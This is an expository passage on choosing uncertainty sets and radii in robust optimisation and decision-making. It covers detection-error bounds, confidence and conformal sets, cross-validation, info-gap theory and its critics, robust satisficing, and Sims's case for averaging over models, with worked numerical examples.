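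Exact error rates are hard to calculate for nonlinear models. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) derives an upper bound instead, which is ½exp(−Ts²/8) for a constant shift s and T observations. For 200 observations and a shift of 0.2, the bound is 18.4% and the exact rate is 7.9%. With 100 observations, setting the bound to 10% admits shifts of up to 0.359, a radius 40% larger than setting the exact rate to 10% would allow.

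Anderson and colleagues also show that a value of θ doesn't carry over from one problem to another. In their model of consumption, the same θ produces a worst-case model that is easier to detect when growth is persistent, so they recommend adjusting θ to the detection error in each setting. They describe their test as deliberately too simple, because it compares only two models and treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. It also doesn't account for how much a mistake would harm the decision-maker.

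In *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, Balter and Pelsser (2015) object that this procedure fixes θ only after solving the problem, and separately for every problem. They instead set the radius in advance, using a hypothetical future test of the nominal model. If the test may wrongly reject the nominal model 5% of the time and must detect a false one 80% of the time, the limit on the shift is 2.48/√T. They prove that this limit also covers shifts that vary over time or respond to events.

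Here T is the number of years for which the modeller expects no structural break. A horizon of 25 years gives a limit of 0.5 standard deviations a year, so an investor who maximises her guaranteed return and can hold cash would avoid any asset with an annual Sharpe ratio below 0.5. Fixing the radius in advance stops her from tuning it to get the answer she wants, but the solution can still be uninformative.

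Balter and Pelsser also convert their limit to other distances. Over the whole horizon, it corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.08 and a chi-square divergence of 468. A radius that is cautious for one distance can be negligible for another, so it is a mistake to copy a radius from a paper that uses a different distance.

### Confidence regions, conformal sets and cross-validation

A confidence region contains the true parameters in a chosen share of samples, such as 95%. Whenever it does, every decision performs at least as well as its worst case over the region. For the mean of 100 observations with unit variance, the 95% interval extends 0.196 on either side of the estimate.

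Even unlimited data may leave several models possible, and then it matters what the region covers. In *Set coverage and robust policy*, Henry and Onatski (2021) describe a planner who can offer education to women, to men or to everyone. She knows that half the population is female and half is talented. In one possible model all the talented people are women, and in the other they are all men. The planner gains B for each talented person who gets the offer, and loses B for each talented person who doesn't and each untalented person who does.

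Offering education to everyone gives an average benefit of 0 in both models. Offering it only to women gives B/2 if the talented people are women and −B if they are men. A region that contains each model in 95% of samples may contain both in as few as 90%. If it leaves out the model in which the talented people are men, the planner offers education only to women and believes she has guaranteed B/2, although −B is still possible.

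Henry and Onatski conclude that the region should contain, with 95% probability, all the models that the data can't distinguish. This region has to be larger than one that contains the true model with 95% probability. The smaller region is enough if the planner only wants a guarantee that holds under the true model in 95% of samples.

Conformal prediction replaces assumptions about the shape of the distribution with the weaker assumption that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) uses it to build ellipsoids. In the simplest version, the modeller fits a prediction to part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. With 99 held-out observations and a target of 90%, the radius is the 90th smallest error. A new observation then has at least a 90% chance of falling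 within that radius, and at most a 91% chance if no two errors can be equal.

This guarantee concerns the next outcome, not the average, so the set doesn't shrink to a point as data accumulate.

| Set for a quantity with unit variance | Radius, 100 observations | Radius, 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.196 | 0.020 |
| Means with a detection error of at least 10% | 0.256 | 0.026 |
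| 95% conformal set for the next outcome (normal data) | about 2 | about 2 |

A conformal set suits a requirement that must hold tomorrow, such as meeting the next day's demand. It is far too large for the investor who cares about the average return, and optimising over it always leads to holding cash. With only eight held-out observations, the set has to include every possible outcome, because even a radius equal to the largest error can't guarantee 90% coverage.

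Cross-validation selects the radius of the set by performance rather than coverage. The modeller solves the problem at several radii on part of the data, tests each decision on the rest, repeats this with different splits and keeps the radius with the best average result. This estimates ordinary performance on similar data, but not performance in a disaster that the data don't contain.

Validation on held-out data can also pick too large a radius by chance. If the investor's true average return is 0.2 standard deviations, the average of 20 held-out observations is negative in 19% of samples. In those samples, any radius large enough to keep the investor in cash scores best. Training on only part of the data also requires a larger radius than training on all of it. If the right radius is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of observations, a radius chosen by training on half the data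 is 41% too large for the full dataset. Training on nine tenths of the data reduces the excess to 5%.

### Why the set can miss the truth

A guarantee is valid if the uncertainty set contains the true model, but it can also be valid if the set doesn't. Johnstone and Cox illustrate robust optimisation with two uncertain costs, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whose correlation is 0.5. The decision-maker chooses how to divide one unit between them. When the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid of radius 2, the best choice is an equal split, with a worst-case cost of 1.73. If the costs are normally distributed, the ellipsoid contains only 86% of outcomes, yet the equal split costs more than 1.73 in just 2.3% of cases. In most of the outcomes outside the ellipsoid, the equal split still costs no more than 1.73, for example because both costs are unusually low.

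The gap between the radius needed to protect one decision and the radius needed to contain all the true values grows with the number of uncertain quantities. For any decision x fixed in advance, the guarantee a₀'x − δ‖Σ^½x‖ fails only if a₀'x overestimates the true total by more than δ standard errors. With normal errors, δ = 1.645 limits the probability of failure to 5%, however many quantities there are. With ten quantities, an ellipsoid of that radius contains all the true values in only about 1% of samples, and 95% coverage requires a radius of 4.28.

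The smaller radius isn't safe if the modeller uses the same data to choose x, because she has often overestimated the gains of the decision that looks best. She can check the chosen decision on fresh data, or limit herself to a short list drawn up in advance. For a list of 20 candidates, a radius of 2.81 keeps the chance that any of the guarantees fails below 5%.

The investor in ten assets, whose best portfolio had an estimated annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, needed 73 years of data before her guarantee was positive. If she chooses a portfolio with the same ratio from a list fixed in advance, she needs far fewer years of data.

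| What the guarantee must cover | Radius δ | Years of data |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio fixed in advance | 1.645 | 11 |
| 20 portfolios fixed in advance | 2.81 | 32 |
| Every possible portfolio | 4.28 | 73 |

Russel and Petrik's sets for transition laws, which need only be safe for the relevant values, rely on the same idea.

### Fixing the performance instead of the radius

In some methods, the decision-maker does not choose a radius but instead states the performance she needs and looks for the decision that tolerates the most error. In info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, the robustness of a decision is the largest radius at which it still meets the target under every model in the set.

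If the investor needs a gain of 1% and invests a share x of her money, she reaches it as long as the error in her estimated return of 5% is at most 5 − 1/x percentage points. She can tolerate an error of 3 points if she invests half her money and 4 if she invests everything. Under info-gap, she would therefore invest everything, which is also optimal in the ordinary worst-case problem with radius ρ = 4. She has chosen the gain she wants guaranteed and calculated the radius from it.

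An unsuitable target causes the same failures as an unsuitable radius. A target of 6% is infeasible even without errors. A target of zero makes cash the most robust choice whatever the estimate, because cash meets it however large the error is. The advantage of choosing a target instead of a radius is that people often know what performance they need better than they know how wrong their model might be.

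Long, Sim and Zhou's robust satisficing also starts from a target, but it allows the decision to miss the target when the model is wrong. It selects the decision with the smallest k such that, under every model, the shortfall is at most k times that model's distance from the nominal one. If the investor's error can be arbitrarily large, k equals her share x. She therefore chooses 0.2, the smallest share that meets the target when her estimate is correct.

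| Error in the estimated return (points) | Gain from x = 1 | Gain from x = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | −1% | −0.2% |
| 10 | −5% | −1% |

Investing everything is better for errors below 5 points and worse for larger ones. If she knows the error can't exceed some limit below 5, robust satisficing also recommends investing everything. So the size of the set of possible models still matters, even though she never chose a radius.

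Robust satisficing looks for the smallest k, which is the same as finding the smallest penalty weight θ at which some decision's penalised worst case still meets the target. Below the breakdown point every penalised worst case is infinitely bad, so the method can't select a weight there. In the worked control example, if the engineer accepts a guaranteed cost 10% above the nominal optimum, the smallest suitable weight is θ = 3.58, well above the breakdown point of 2. If she accepts a cost of at least twice the square of the starting state, the smallest weight falls to 2. For the insurer's Pareto claims with a KL penalty, no finite weight meets any target.

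Moshe Sniedovich is a persistent critic of info-gap theory. In *Review # 30*, an essay on his website, Sniedovich (2011) examines a paper by Ben-Haim and Scott Cogan about approximating an uncertain mechanical oscillator. He argues that info-gap analyses the worst case only near the estimate, although its users present it as a method for severe uncertainty. The calculation expands a set around the estimate until the decision first fails, and leaves out everything beyond that point.

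Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, with an estimate of 50. One design works only between 45 and 55, and another works everywhere except between 47 and 48. Info-gap ranks the first design higher because it tolerates an error of 5, while the second tolerates an error of only 2. This ranking is sensible if the estimate is accurate to within 5. If the estimate is little more than a guess, the second design is much better, since it fails on only 1% of the range. Sniedovich favours measures that are calculated over the whole range of possible values.

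Ben-Haim and Cogan defend the method by arguing that nobody knows a realistic worst case, so the analysis should place no upper limit on the error. Sniedovich replies that this doesn't matter because the performance requirement stops the set from growing anyway, and the formula supports him on this point.

They also prove that, in their problem, the decision with the greatest info-gap robustness has the highest probability of success, even though nobody knows the probabilities. This would answer the objection if it held generally, but in their problem, as in the investor's, one decision meets the target whenever any other does, so it is the most likely to succeed under any distribution. Sniedovich considers such cases trivial and quotes the doctoral thesis of Lior Davidovitch, who expects the strong form of this result to be very rare when several quantities are uncertain. Sniedovich's essay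 is polemical and not peer-reviewed, but readers can check the argument. Info-gap theory still suits a modeller who trusts her estimate but can't say how far off it might be.

### Averaging over models

A decision-maker who is willing to assign probabilities to the models can maximise average performance instead. Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, uses a small example in which a policy-maker wants to reach a target y with an instrument x. The result is ax, and the loss is proportional to (y − ax)². If the uncertain coefficient a has a mean of m and a variance of σ², the best choice on average is

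x = my/(m² + σ²).

If the policy-maker instead allows any a within ρ of m and minimises the worst loss, the best choice when ρ is below m is x = y/m, which makes the losses at the two extremes equal. Once ρ exceeds m, the sign of the effect is uncertain and the best choice is zero. The table compares the two approaches for m = 1.

| σ or ρ | Best x/y on average | Best x/y in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
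| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 |

Averaging reduces the response gradually as uncertainty increases, so the estimate always has some effect. The worst-case rule leaves the response unchanged until ρ reaches 1, then cuts it to zero. Combining the nominal and worst-case criteria moves the threshold. If the original investor weights her nominal and worst-case gains equally, she holds cash only when ρ is above 10, instead of 5.

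Averaging over models doesn't fix every breakdown, because any positive weight on a model with an infinite average claim makes the overall average infinite. The result also depends on the probabilities chosen for the models, and the original reason for considering the worst case was to avoid choosing them.

Sims doubts that avoiding it is an advantage. He regards the worst-case rule as a shortcut that can suggest beliefs worth considering, and wants users to compare those beliefs with what they actually think. Where a saddle point exists, the worst-case decision is also optimal under some distribution over the models. The modeller can calculate that distribution and ask whether anybody would believe it. In the example with quadratic costs, anybody relying on the result for θ = 1.01 would have to believe the noise had 101 times its nominal variance. Sims would discard a result that requires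 such a belief.

Anderson and colleagues' detection errors can help set the size by keeping the worst-case model close enough to the nominal one that the data can't rule it out. But the Pareto claims show that a model can be absurd even when it is almost impossible to distinguish from the nominal one.

Sims also warns that people who apply the worst-case rule separately to each choice can accept a combination of deals that is certain to lose money. Suppose someone believes that between 40 and 60 of the 100 balls in urn B are red and the rest are black. She owns two tickets for a single draw, one paying $100 if the ball is red and the other paying $100 if it is black. Each ticket on its own has a worst-case value of $40, so she would sell each for $41. She would then receive $82 for a pair that is certain to pay $100.

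He also worries that researchers may include the wrong models. The monetary policy studies he reviews consider errors in the coefficients of approximate models, which are convenient to analyse. They leave out questions he thinks matter more, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether the central bank could lose control of falling prices. A central bank could choose a very large radius for the coefficients and still have no protection against a deflationary spiral, because none of the models in its set allows one.
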